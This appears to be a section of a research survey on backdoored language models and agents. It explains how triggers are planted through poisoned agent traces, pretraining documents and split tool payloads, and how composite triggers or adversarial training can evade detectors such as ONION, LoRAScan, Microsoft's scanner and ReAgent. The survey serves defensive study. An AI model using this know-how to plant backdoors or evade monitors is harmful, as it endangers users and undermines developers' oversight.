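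## Can the attack start from a clean model? Poisoned training traces, poisoned tools and field reports

In nearly all the experiments with trained backdoors, the attacker trained the model. An attacker who controls only a web page or a tool needs someone else to train the model. In conventional fine-tuning, this attacker's text can supply the trigger but not the harmful response.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found a way around this. Many developers fine-tune a small "student" model on traces, which are recorded sessions of a larger "teacher" model working through tasks. If the teacher reads a page containing a prompt injection and obeys it, the trace contains both the attacker's text and the harmful action, and the student learns to reproduce the action.

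### A prompt injection in the training data

Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. They compare it with two other attacks, in which the attacker either supplies poisoned traces directly or publishes a backdoored model that the developer then fine-tunes on clean data. Environment poisoning requires no access to the model or the dataset.

They tested it in τ-Bench, which simulates customer service with tools, and in WebArena, a set of working websites built for testing agents. The injected text was an instruction to send private information, such as the customer's details or the user's goal, to an outside server. It came from a compromised tool in τ-Bench and from hidden page elements in WebArena.

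The WebArena traces also went through two filters. Some copies of Llama-3.1-70B explored the sites, another wrote a plausible goal for what each explorer had done, and another kept only the traces that made sense for that goal. The poisoned traces that passed made up 2.3% of the training set. In the table, a training example is a whole session in τ-Bench and a single step in WebArena.

| | τ-Bench (Qwen 2.5 7B) | WebArena (Llama 3.1 8B) |
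| --- | --- | --- |
| Training examples | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.7% |
| Tasks completed before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

A developer would therefore see a much better agent. The improvement comes from ordinary training, since the same Qwen model completed 41.7% of τ-Bench tasks after fine-tuning on clean traces.

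The results don't show that a harmless trigger can be planted this way, because the injected instructions themselves served as the trigger in the tests, even though the researchers' formal description separates the two. The student already obeyed those instructions 17% or 41% of the time before the training, so the training made it far more susceptible to one particular prompt injection. Some of that increase might come from fine-tuning in general, because a student that can barely use a website beforehand may also fail at the attacker's task. Testing the same injection on a student trained on clean traces would settle this.

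### A hundred poisoned traces were enough for one trigger

The experiments with directly supplied traces did use harmless-looking triggers. In τ-Bench, the trigger was a privacy notice in a customer record, and in WebArena, it was a hidden passage about website accessibility.

The backdoor appeared suddenly in τ-Bench. The 7-billion-parameter student never took the harmful action with 40 poisoned traces, took it in 1.0% of tests with 80, and took it in 97.1% with 100, which is 2.5% of the original dataset. In WebArena, the smallest number of poisoned steps that had any effect was 225, and 454 gave a success rate of 99.1%. These counts are similar to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining, but the tasks and training methods differ too much for the similarity to mean much.

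Larger student models were no safer. With 200 poisoned traces, the attack succeeded in 99.7% of tests on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, but in only 47.0% of those on a 3-billion-parameter model. The backdoor also carried over to other tasks. After training on retail traces, the 7B model took the harmful action in 82.1% of airline tests, while the 3B model did so in 1.0%.

The wording of the trigger also mattered. With 5% poisoning in WebArena, a 100-token version of the accessibility passage succeeded in 98.2% of tests, but a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length succeeded in only 8.4%. At 25% poisoning, the random string succeeded in 59.0%. This suggests that an attacker who can add only a few examples would do better with ordinary text than with rare strings.

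### Could poisoned pages teach a composite trigger?

Each trigger that Boisvert and colleagues tested was a single block of text, not a composite, and they ran no tests with only part of it. We therefore can't tell from the threshold of about 100 traces how many a composite trigger would need.

In principle, an attacker could plant a composite trigger through web pages. Some pages would contain both trigger parts and an injection, and others would contain only one part and no injection. On the one-part pages, the teacher would carry on with its task, and its traces would serve as negative examples without the attacker having to write them.

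However, the injection would be in every poisoned trace and in no negative example, so the student could learn to react to it and ignore the trigger parts, much as Lin and colleagues' image classifier learned to react to the seam between two pictures. The attacker can't remove the injection from the traces, but the developer's cleaning program might. If it deleted the suspicious instructions and kept the teacher's action, the trigger parts would be the best remaining predictor of that action. Deleting the whole trace would be safer. Nobody appears to have tested either case.

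The one study here that put a composite trigger into an agent's training traces needed far more control over those traces than someone who controls only web pages would have. Syros and colleagues used a trigger that combined a string in a tool result with a tool on the agent's list. They removed that tool from every training session, then put it back only where they wanted it. They also wrote reasoning for negative examples in which the string appeared without the tool, and converted half of these to the format of a different harness.

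### Screening the traces and training the model again

Before training, a developer can run the traces through a safety classifier to filter out poisoned ones. Boisvert and colleagues tried four classifiers on the traces from environment poisoning. AprielGuard did best on WebArena, where it found 69.3% of the poisoned examples and flagged no clean ones. Two of the others found none of the poisoned examples. On τ-Bench, the classifier with the highest detection rate found 20.8% of the poisoned examples but also flagged 50.3% of the clean data, apparently because customer records contain many addresses and card numbers.

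Boisvert and colleagues conclude that enough poisoned examples would remain after AprielGuard's screening for the attack to work. The evidence for this is good in τ-Bench, where about 158 of the 200 would remain and 100 were enough in the direct attack. In WebArena, about 380 would remain, which is more than the 225 that first had any effect but fewer than the 454 that gave near-certain success, so the screening might have weakened the attack considerably. The researchers did not train a student on the screened data, and the thresholds come from a different trigger.

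Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In the tests that began with a backdoored model, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in τ-Bench after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, and every time in WebArena. But the researchers had planted these backdoors with 25% or 50% poisoned data, far more than a few bad web pages would contribute. In τ-Bench, the learning rate for the clean training was also a tenth of the rate used to plant the backdoor, so each update changed the model much less.

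Reinforcement learning on 200 clean τ-Bench tasks didn't help either. It raised task completion from 35.4% to 45.3% but left the attack success rate at 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks, so the model never lost reward for reacting to it. Syros and colleagues got a similar result with their single trigger, which succeeded in 94.8% of tests before reinforcement learning and 96.2% afterwards.

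Other agent backdoors are less durable. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined a wide range of them and found that later fine-tuning can erase a backdoor, weaken it, leave it intact or redirect it. A composite trigger could also fail if further training weakened the model's response to just one part. Further training could also weaken what the model learned from negative examples, so that one part alone is enough to activate the backdoor. To distinguish these two outcomes, experiments would have to measure the attack success rate and the false trigger rate before and after the clean training.

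### Planting the rule before the model becomes an agent

The training objective is less of an obstacle in pretraining, where the model learns to predict whole documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker can only add documents to the pretraining text. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from poisoned documents. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The attack succeeds if the agent writes a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

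Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations imitate a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the harmful command. Declarations are ordinary-looking technical texts, such as changelogs or manuals, that present the link between trigger and command as fact. The table shows how often the finished 4B agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

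| Trigger | Demonstrations | Declarations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| file path containing a certain company's name | 3.2% | 92.7% |
| rare string in text added to the request | 0.0% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt is lower. If every request were equally susceptible, 92.7% over 32 attempts would mean about 8% per attempt, and 10.5% would mean about 0.35%. The real averages are higher if some requests are much more susceptible than others. An attacker who reaches many users may need only one success. However, these figures can't be compared directly with the success rates reported by Boisvert and colleagues.

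Control tests link the behaviour to the poisoned documents. Models trained without them never wrote the command, and the poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. The attack also became more effective with model size. With the file-path trigger and declarations, its success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest.

The attacker doesn't have to deliver the file-path trigger once the agent is in use, because users at the target company type such paths themselves. The trigger also worked with paths that were not in the training text. It would be hard to filter out, since the agent needs the path to do its job.

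The number of poisoned documents is a bigger obstacle. Syros and colleagues' full set of declarations contained 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500, the rare string succeeded on only 1.4% of requests over 32 attempts. Results also varied a lot between runs. One run with the full set reached 20.0%, almost twice the three-run average of 10.5%.

Getting text into the training data may be the easier part. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could post text in public comment sections on pages that developers later crawl.

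Declarations might suit composite triggers because a sentence can state that two conditions must both hold. A model might learn the rule from such sentences without a negative example for every partial trigger. Hu and colleagues did not test this, and they list triggers that require combining conditions among the things their work does not establish.

### A backdoor in the tools instead of the model

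*Collaborative Shadows* (2025) describes a backdoor for systems in which several agents work together. The attacker places pieces of the backdoor in several of the agents' tools. Each piece does nothing alone, and the attack begins only when the agents interact in a particular sequence. The paper reports success rates above 95% in a sandbox, with no loss of performance on normal tasks.

The attack changes no model weights. It is a backdoor in the broader computer-security sense of a hidden function that someone has built into a system and can activate later. The behaviour stays dormant during normal use, and the order in which the agents work acts as a trigger. This resembles the ordered trigger of Qiu and colleagues, whose shopping agent had to encounter three strings in sequence.

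The pieces are closer to a split payload, because the harmful content is in the tools, not in the model's weights, and the agents put it together as they work. Removing the tools would end the attack. Replacing the model with a clean copy would not, although it would remove a trained backdoor. A scan of the model's weights would find nothing, and someone inspecting the tools would have to consider them together to find the attack.

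The attacker must also control several tools that the same system uses, and the agents must use them in the right order. A sandbox built to test the attack can't show how often both conditions would be met elsewhere.

Coding assistants can also put together an attack from pieces. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August on controlled tests in which assistants that were connected to a malicious outside server combined separate, routine-looking instructions and sent the server private files.

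### No confirmed case in a deployed system

As of early December 2026, no confirmed case of a composite backdoor in a deployed model or agent appears to be public. Recent news about backdoored agents mostly concerns research. In November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) described in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and published models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. In *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Pogorelec (2026) reported on Lazarus, which implants a backdoor by making small changes to a model without retraining it.

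StepSecurity describes a June 2026 incident in which someone used a contributor's compromised account to add configuration files to a Microsoft repository. The files ran code when a developer opened the repository in an AI coding tool or another code editor, so the attack needed no backdoor in any model. Hours later, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories.

The lack of reports is weak evidence that composite backdoors don't exist, because their designers try to prevent accidental activation. Microsoft makes a similar point about backdoored language models in general, which behave normally under almost all conditions.

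An invented example shows how little the silence can mean. Suppose a backdoored model has handled 100,000 tasks, and that each accidental activation has a 10% chance of being noticed and traced to the model:

| Trigger occurs by accident in | Expected activations | Chance that no case comes to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 100 | about 0.003% |
| 1 in 1 million tasks | 0.1 | about 99% |

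Seeing no backdoor behavior would be strong evidence against a backdoor with the more common trigger, but very weak evidence against one with the rarer trigger. In the rarer case, someone who initially thought a backdoor was 10% likely would still think it 9.9% likely after 100,000 uneventful tasks. The evidence is stronger if the backdoor often reacts to partial triggers, as many of the trained models did.

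Deliberate use of a backdoor would leave more evidence, such as stolen files or an unexplained command in a log. But investigators who found odd text from a web page in the agent's context could easily blame prompt injection. They could tell a backdoor from prompt injection by running the same context through a clean copy of the model, but if the log were missing one part of the trigger, even the backdoored model would behave normally.

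There may also be no cases to find. An attacker who can already get a malicious file into a repository, or persuade a developer to connect a malicious server, has little reason to train a composite backdoor first.

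## Tests of detectors on language models and agents

Someone who suspects a backdoor can check a model's input text, its weights and internal activity, or its output text. With an agent, they can also check its full sequence of actions. Dividing a trigger into harmless parts should help an attacker most against checks that examine incoming text one piece at a time, and least against checks that examine only what the model does.

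### Filters on the incoming text

ONION finds words that don't fit by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the text's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a rare string like "cf" in an ordinary sentence raises it sharply. ONION removes the words whose deletion lowers perplexity most.

Huang and colleagues ran ONION on prompts with one trigger word in the instruction and one in the input. It removed none of the trigger words in the instructions and 12.1% of those in the inputs. The backdoor needs both words, so removing either should stop it, and ONION would have stopped roughly 12% of the attacks.

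They explain that ordinary words barely change the perplexity, but their measurements suggest that position matters too. On the Emotion dataset, adding "instantly" to the end of the instruction raised its perplexity by about 505, and adding both trigger words there raised it by about 1,600. In the ONION test, the trigger word was the second word of the instruction, where an adverb reads more naturally.

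Tong and colleagues also tested ONION on conversations with one trigger part in each of two messages. The table shows how often the model still gave the refusal the attacker wanted after 5% of its training data had been poisoned. BKI, or Backdoor Keyword Identification, filters out the words that most influence the model's internal activity.

| Model and type of trigger | No defence | ONION | BKI |
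| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, rare letters | 99.1% | 1.7% | 99.0% |
| Mistral-7B, names | 97.6% | 54.6% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-7B, optimised strings | 93.9% | 11.8% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, rare letters | 75.0% | 70.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, names | 62.9% | 54.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, optimised strings | 64.8% | 31.1% | 63.6% |

Every trigger in the table has two parts. In Mistral-7B, ONION almost eliminated the attack with rare letters but stopped less than half of the attacks with names. The choice of words therefore matters more than splitting the trigger. Llama-3-8B with rare letters looks like an exception, partly because this model often refused even without a trigger. With 20% poisoning, ONION cut the rate for this model and trigger from 99.7% to 6.8%.

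ONION can also miss a trigger that is a single ordinary word. When Li and colleagues ranked the words in agents' inputs by ONION's suspicion score, trigger words such as "update" were about 21 places from the top on average, while "cf" came first.

BKI made almost no difference. Tong and colleagues say this is because single words have little effect on the output and only the combination matters. That would be true if BKI scored each message separately. But if it scored the messages together, deleting either part of a strict AND trigger would restore the normal answer, so a test that deletes words from the whole conversation should find both parts. Such a test would be more likely to miss two independent triggers, because either one keeps the backdoor active when the other is deleted.

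IMBERT removes words with suspiciously high scores in the model's own attention, which determines how strongly each word affects the processing of others. When Huang and colleagues tested it on Emotion with 10% poisoning, the composite attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time. They suspect that attention is harder to interpret in models trained to predict the next word than in ordinary text classifiers. They did not try IMBERT on a single-word version of the attack, so the result doesn't show that dividing the trigger caused IMBERT to fail.

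STRIP, a detector for images, blends a suspicious picture with many clean ones and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. A backdoored input should keep producing the attacker's answer, while the answer to a clean input should change. Huang and colleagues adapted STRIP to their backdoor, whose trigger is a red patch in the picture and a word in the question. They blended each picture with 100 others and left the question unchanged. At a threshold that flagged 10% of clean inputs, STRIP caught fewer than 30% of the backdoored ones, compared with the 10% that random flagging would have caught.

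They attribute this to the question, because a model asked about the weather may keep its answer even when the new pictures show no weather. Dividing the trigger could also hurt STRIP because, if blending makes the patch unrecognisable, the backdoor stops activating and the answers vary as they would for a clean input.

### Why checking one part at a time can fail completely

Suppose a filter reads one passage at a time, and let *R* be the set of passages it flags. Its detection rate is P(*R* | attack), the chance that it flags a passage containing a trigger part. Its false alarm rate is P(*R* | normal). If passages from attacks are exactly as likely as normal ones to have any given content, then for every possible *R*

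P(*R* | attack) = P(*R* | normal)

If each passage of an attack is indistinguishable from a normal passage, a filter that checks passages one at a time and flags 5% of the normal ones will also catch 5% of the attack passages. This is no better than flagging passages at random. If 1 passage in 1,000 belongs to an attack, so does 1 flagged passage in 1,000. A more capable classifier would not help, because a single passage doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two kinds apart. The same limit applies to systems of several agents, where a monitor that checks each message alone can miss an attack that is recognisable only from the messages together.

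Real triggers rarely meet this condition exactly. For example, the word "frankly" might be one part of a trigger and appear in 1% of normal inputs. A filter that flagged the word would catch every input containing that part, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

A trigger part can evade even a filter that checks for it if practically every normal input contains that part. One part of the trigger used by Syros and colleagues was a tool listed in every Claude Code session, so its presence is no evidence of an attack. But the parts can't all be that common, or the backdoor would activate constantly. If two parts are each in 90% of normal inputs, at least 80% of those inputs contain both. If a two-part trigger rarely activates by accident, at least one part must be missing from about half or more of normal inputs.

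The attacker therefore relies on the defender not knowing which words to look for. Checking all the text together removes the mathematical limit, but the search is still hard because a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 1.25 billion pairs, and ordinary text is full of pairs that the defender has never seen together. It would be easier to get the words from the model.

### Spikes of activity inside an adapter

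Many developers adapt a language model by training a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. LoRAScan, developed by Obidov and colleagues, checks inputs to a model whose adapter comes from an untrusted source.

An adapter is attached to the network at many sites. At each site, it first compresses the activity for every token into a few numbers. LoRAScan measures the size of these numbers at each token and calculates a spike score,

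*s* = *M* × ln(1 + *M* / *ā*)

where *M* is the largest size and *ā* the average. If five tokens have sizes 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, then *M* is 6, *ā* is 2 and the score is 8.3. If all five have size 1, the score is 0.7. The score is therefore high when the adapter reacts strongly to a few tokens in particular.

A divided trigger might produce two spikes. If the sizes are 6, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the average rises to 3 and the score falls to 6.6. In a 1,000-token prompt, though, the second spike would hardly change the average or the score. Dividing the trigger should therefore have little effect on the score, unless each part causes a much smaller spike than a single trigger would.

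Before using the adapter, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts through it. LoRAScan selects the 5% of sites where the spike score varies least and sets a threshold for their combined score. It then rejects any prompt that scores above the threshold before the model answers. LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of prompts with a trigger when it used the most stable 5% of sites, 81.2% when it used all sites and 54.9% when it used a random 5%.

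These rates come from 75 adapters with five kinds of backdoor, one of them a composite trigger whose parts had to appear in a set order. The composite triggers have no separate detection rate, but the totals set a lower limit. LoRAScan missed about 188 of the 12,475 prompts with triggers, which were divided evenly among the five kinds. Even if all 188 were among the 2,495 composite prompts, it rejected more than 92% of those. The rate for a single adapter could be lower, perhaps about 75% in the worst case. Triggered prompts typically had higher spike scores than clean ones in every adapter, including the 15 with composite triggers.

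LoRAScan has the best result so far for detecting composite triggers in language models, but it also rejected 3.4% of clean prompts. The researchers had set the threshold to reject about 0.1%, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. An agent sends the model a new prompt at every step. If each step had an independent 3.4% chance of rejection, LoRAScan would interrupt about half of normal 20-step tasks.

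The clean prompts were not partial triggers, so the test doesn't show how LoRAScan reacts to one part alone. If it reacts strongly, it could stop an attack on an agent as soon as the first part arrives, but it would also reject normal inputs that contain an ordinary word from the trigger.

LoRAScan also needs access to the adapter's internal activity, so it has nothing to monitor if an attacker publishes a fully retrained model instead of an adapter. Obidov and colleagues mention that an attacker could train the adapter to avoid spikes, but they did not test this.

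### Recovering trigger words from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for trigger words without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted model trained from the same base. For each token in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the difference in weights acts on that token in the network's early layers. If training taught the model to detect "ledger", the difference should act unusually strongly on that token.

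Ordinary training also changes how a model processes some tokens, so the method needs a handful of clean models for comparison. It converts each token's result σ into a standard score,

*z* = (σ − μ) / *s*

where μ is the average for clean models and *s* is their standard deviation. Suppose a rare word has σ = 8, μ = 3 and *s* = 1. Its score is 5, which is very unusual. A common word with σ = 8, μ = 6 and *s* = 2 has a score of only 1. The method reports the token with the highest score, leaving out punctuation and pieces of fewer than three letters.

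Khilar tested this on small models that answer questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the backdoored model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested. The training data also paired honest answers with prefixes that shared a word with the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". These prefixes worked much like negative examples, so the phrase resembled a composite trigger with two adjacent parts.

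The top-ranked token came from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. These models used only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models on each. In an earlier set of six models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% without lowering accuracy on normal questions. Composite triggers are especially vulnerable to such deletion, because a defender who knows only one part can disable the trigger by removing that part.

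Confirming the backdoor would take more work. If an auditor recovered "frankly" from a model that also required "instantly", typing "frankly" alone would not trigger the backdoor. The auditor might have to try it with each of about 50,000 other tokens, or with more than a billion pairs of tokens if the trigger had three parts. A defender could remove the suspicious word without confirming the backdoor, but this would cause problems if users needed the word, such as "update" in an agent that manages databases.

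Nobody has tested the method on triggers made of common words in separate places. Separation alone should not hide the words, because the method examines each token without assuming where it will occur. Their frequency is a greater problem. Khilar notes that the method works least well on triggers made of common tokens, and it can't report very short words or numbers. It would also miss trigger parts that aren't words, such as an image patch or the length of the input.

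The tests have other limits. The largest model had about 500 million parameters, and all the models learned the same artificial task. An attacker who knew the method could also add its score to the training loss as a penalty. With this change, the method failed on both phrases tested, at every penalty strength, while the attack still succeeded every time. In all eight models trained this way, a trigger token still ranked first at one of the places examined in the network, but it no longer did after Khilar combined the results. A longer list of candidates would have included it, but would probably have produced more false alarms.

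### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues runs the suspect model but doesn't need a trusted copy for comparison. It has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces examples that it memorised during training, and the poisoned ones come out especially often.
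2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It cuts the strings into runs of 2, 5 or 10 consecutive tokens and scores each run as a possible trigger. A suspicious run makes the output more predictable and changes it from the normal answer, and the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether any of them changes the answers in the way a backdoor would.

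The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with one that produces insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 25%. In the models it missed, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step left it out of the top ten.

Neural Cleanse and ABS missed composite backdoors in image classifiers because no small pattern was enough to activate them. Microsoft's scanner would probably have a similar problem with triggers whose words are separated. The leaked examples might well contain both words, but its third step tests only runs of consecutive tokens. If "instantly" is in the instruction and "frankly" is 40 tokens later, no candidate trigger contains both, and either word alone should have no effect.

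The scanner often succeeds with an incomplete trigger, but training with negative examples would remove much of that advantage. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested neither a backdoor trained this way nor a trigger with separate parts.

The scanner could test pairs of candidates, but this would be slow, since 1,000 recurring strings make 499,500 pairs. For an agent with an ordered trigger, the scanner would also have to place the strings in simulated tool outputs in the right order. A person reading the leaked text might still notice that the same odd answer keeps appearing.

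Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers that owners add to identify their models. Microsoft had not tried it on models that also process images, and it recommends the scanner as one of several defences.

The fourth step also requires a way to recognise bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Detecting an agent that buys the wrong product would require a different score.

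### Correcting or monitoring the output

A defence that works on the output doesn't have to find the trigger, so dividing the trigger shouldn't directly weaken the defence. Tong and colleagues proposed one such defence, called decayed contrastive decoding. Researchers can calculate a language model's next-word predictions at its intermediate layers as well as at its last one. The method picks whichever of the last eight layers has predictions that differ most from the final ones, and penalises the words that layer favoured.

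For example, suppose the final layer gives a probability of 0.55 to "As", the first word of the attacker's refusal, and 0.40 to "Sure". The intermediate layer gives them 0.60 and 0.05. Dividing the final values by the intermediate ones gives about 0.9 for "As" and 8 for "Sure", so the model starts with "Sure". The example leaves out an additional rule that excludes improbable words. The correction fades after the first few words, because by then the model is usually answering normally.

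Across the 18 combinations of model, trigger and poisoning rate tested, the attack still succeeded in 0.35% to 31.5% of conversations, with a median of about 12%. The lowest rate, highlighted in the paper's abstract, was for optimised strings in Mistral-7B. The method did much better than ONION against triggers made of names, cutting the success rate in one Llama model from 89.7% to 2.9%, but ONION did better against rare letters in Mistral-7B.

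The method needs no extra runs of the model, but it slightly lowers the quality of normal answers, as judged by GPT-4. Tong and colleagues call the loss marginal and note that the corrected Llama model scored less than one point out of ten below Mistral. That comparison between two models doesn't show how much quality either one lost. Tong and colleagues also did not test whether the correction weakens desirable refusals, such as refusals of harmful requests.

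In these tests, the attacker always aimed to make the model produce the same refusal sentence. An agent's harmful action is often different each time, and it may come after several sentences of reasoning, when the correction has faded. The method might therefore work much less well on agents.

ConfGuard, another defence that monitors the output, rejects answers in which the model is unusually confident about many words in a row. In the comparison by Obidov and colleagues, its success depended on what the attacker wanted the model to write. It caught every attack that made a model refuse. Against backdoors that added negative remarks, it caught 21% in one model and none in the other four, and it also rejected many clean prompts.

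### Comparing an agent's actions with its task

ReAgent, the defence by Li and colleagues, looks for contradictions in an agent's behaviour. At each step, it checks whether the agent's action matches the preceding reasoning. After the task, it reconstructs the user's request from the agent's reasoning alone and compares this with the actual request. If the user asked to update a row and the reconstruction also includes deleting other rows, ReAgent reports a possible backdoor.

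The two checks complement each other. If a backdoor changes only the actions, the actions no longer match the reasoning. If it also changes the reasoning, the reconstructed request no longer matches the real one.

Li and colleagues tested ReAgent with three language models on three tasks, using backdoors of both kinds. They poisoned half of the training data to represent a strong attacker. The ranges cover all three models and both kinds of backdoor:

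| Task | Trigger in the request | Harmful action | Attacks that escaped detection | Normal tasks flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system | ".txt" | delete text files | 24–47% | 3–6% |
| Database | "update" | delete related rows | 2–33% | 5–10% |
| Online shop | "sneaker" | buy Adidas | 10–48% | 12–24% |

With the stronger model GPT-4o on the operating-system task, ReAgent missed 12% of attacks and flagged 6% of normal tasks. Even at these rates, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If 1 task in 1,000 involved an attack, only about 1 alarm in 70 would be real.

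Some false alarms come from harmless differences in wording. For example, ReAgent may treat "below $40.00" and "within my price range" as a contradiction. In one test, asking the model to explain its judgement cut false alarms from 38% to 6% and slightly reduced the number of missed attacks.

The tests used only single words or strings in the user's request as triggers, so they didn't cover composite or ordered triggers. In principle, dividing the trigger shouldn't help the attacker, because ReAgent doesn't look for the trigger. An ordered attack may even give ReAgent more chances to detect it. The shopping agent of Qiu and colleagues takes three malicious actions on the way to the most expensive product, and any of them might contradict the user's request. The agent's rollbacks in response to partial triggers could also look suspicious.

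Harmful steps that look reasonable on their own are harder to detect. ReAgent already has trouble detecting the Adidas backdoor, because buying Adidas sneakers satisfies a request for sneakers. The agents trained by Dai and colleagues spread an attack over several sessions, and in some of them the agent only writes a short note to memory. ReAgent compares the actions in one task with the request for that task, so it might not flag such a note.

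ReAgent also uses the suspect model to judge whether actions, reasoning and request agree. An attacker who controls the training could teach the model to approve its own harmful actions, though using a separate trusted model as the judge would avoid this. Another weakness is that ReAgent makes the comparison with the user's request only after the agent has finished, when the agent may already have deleted files or sent data.
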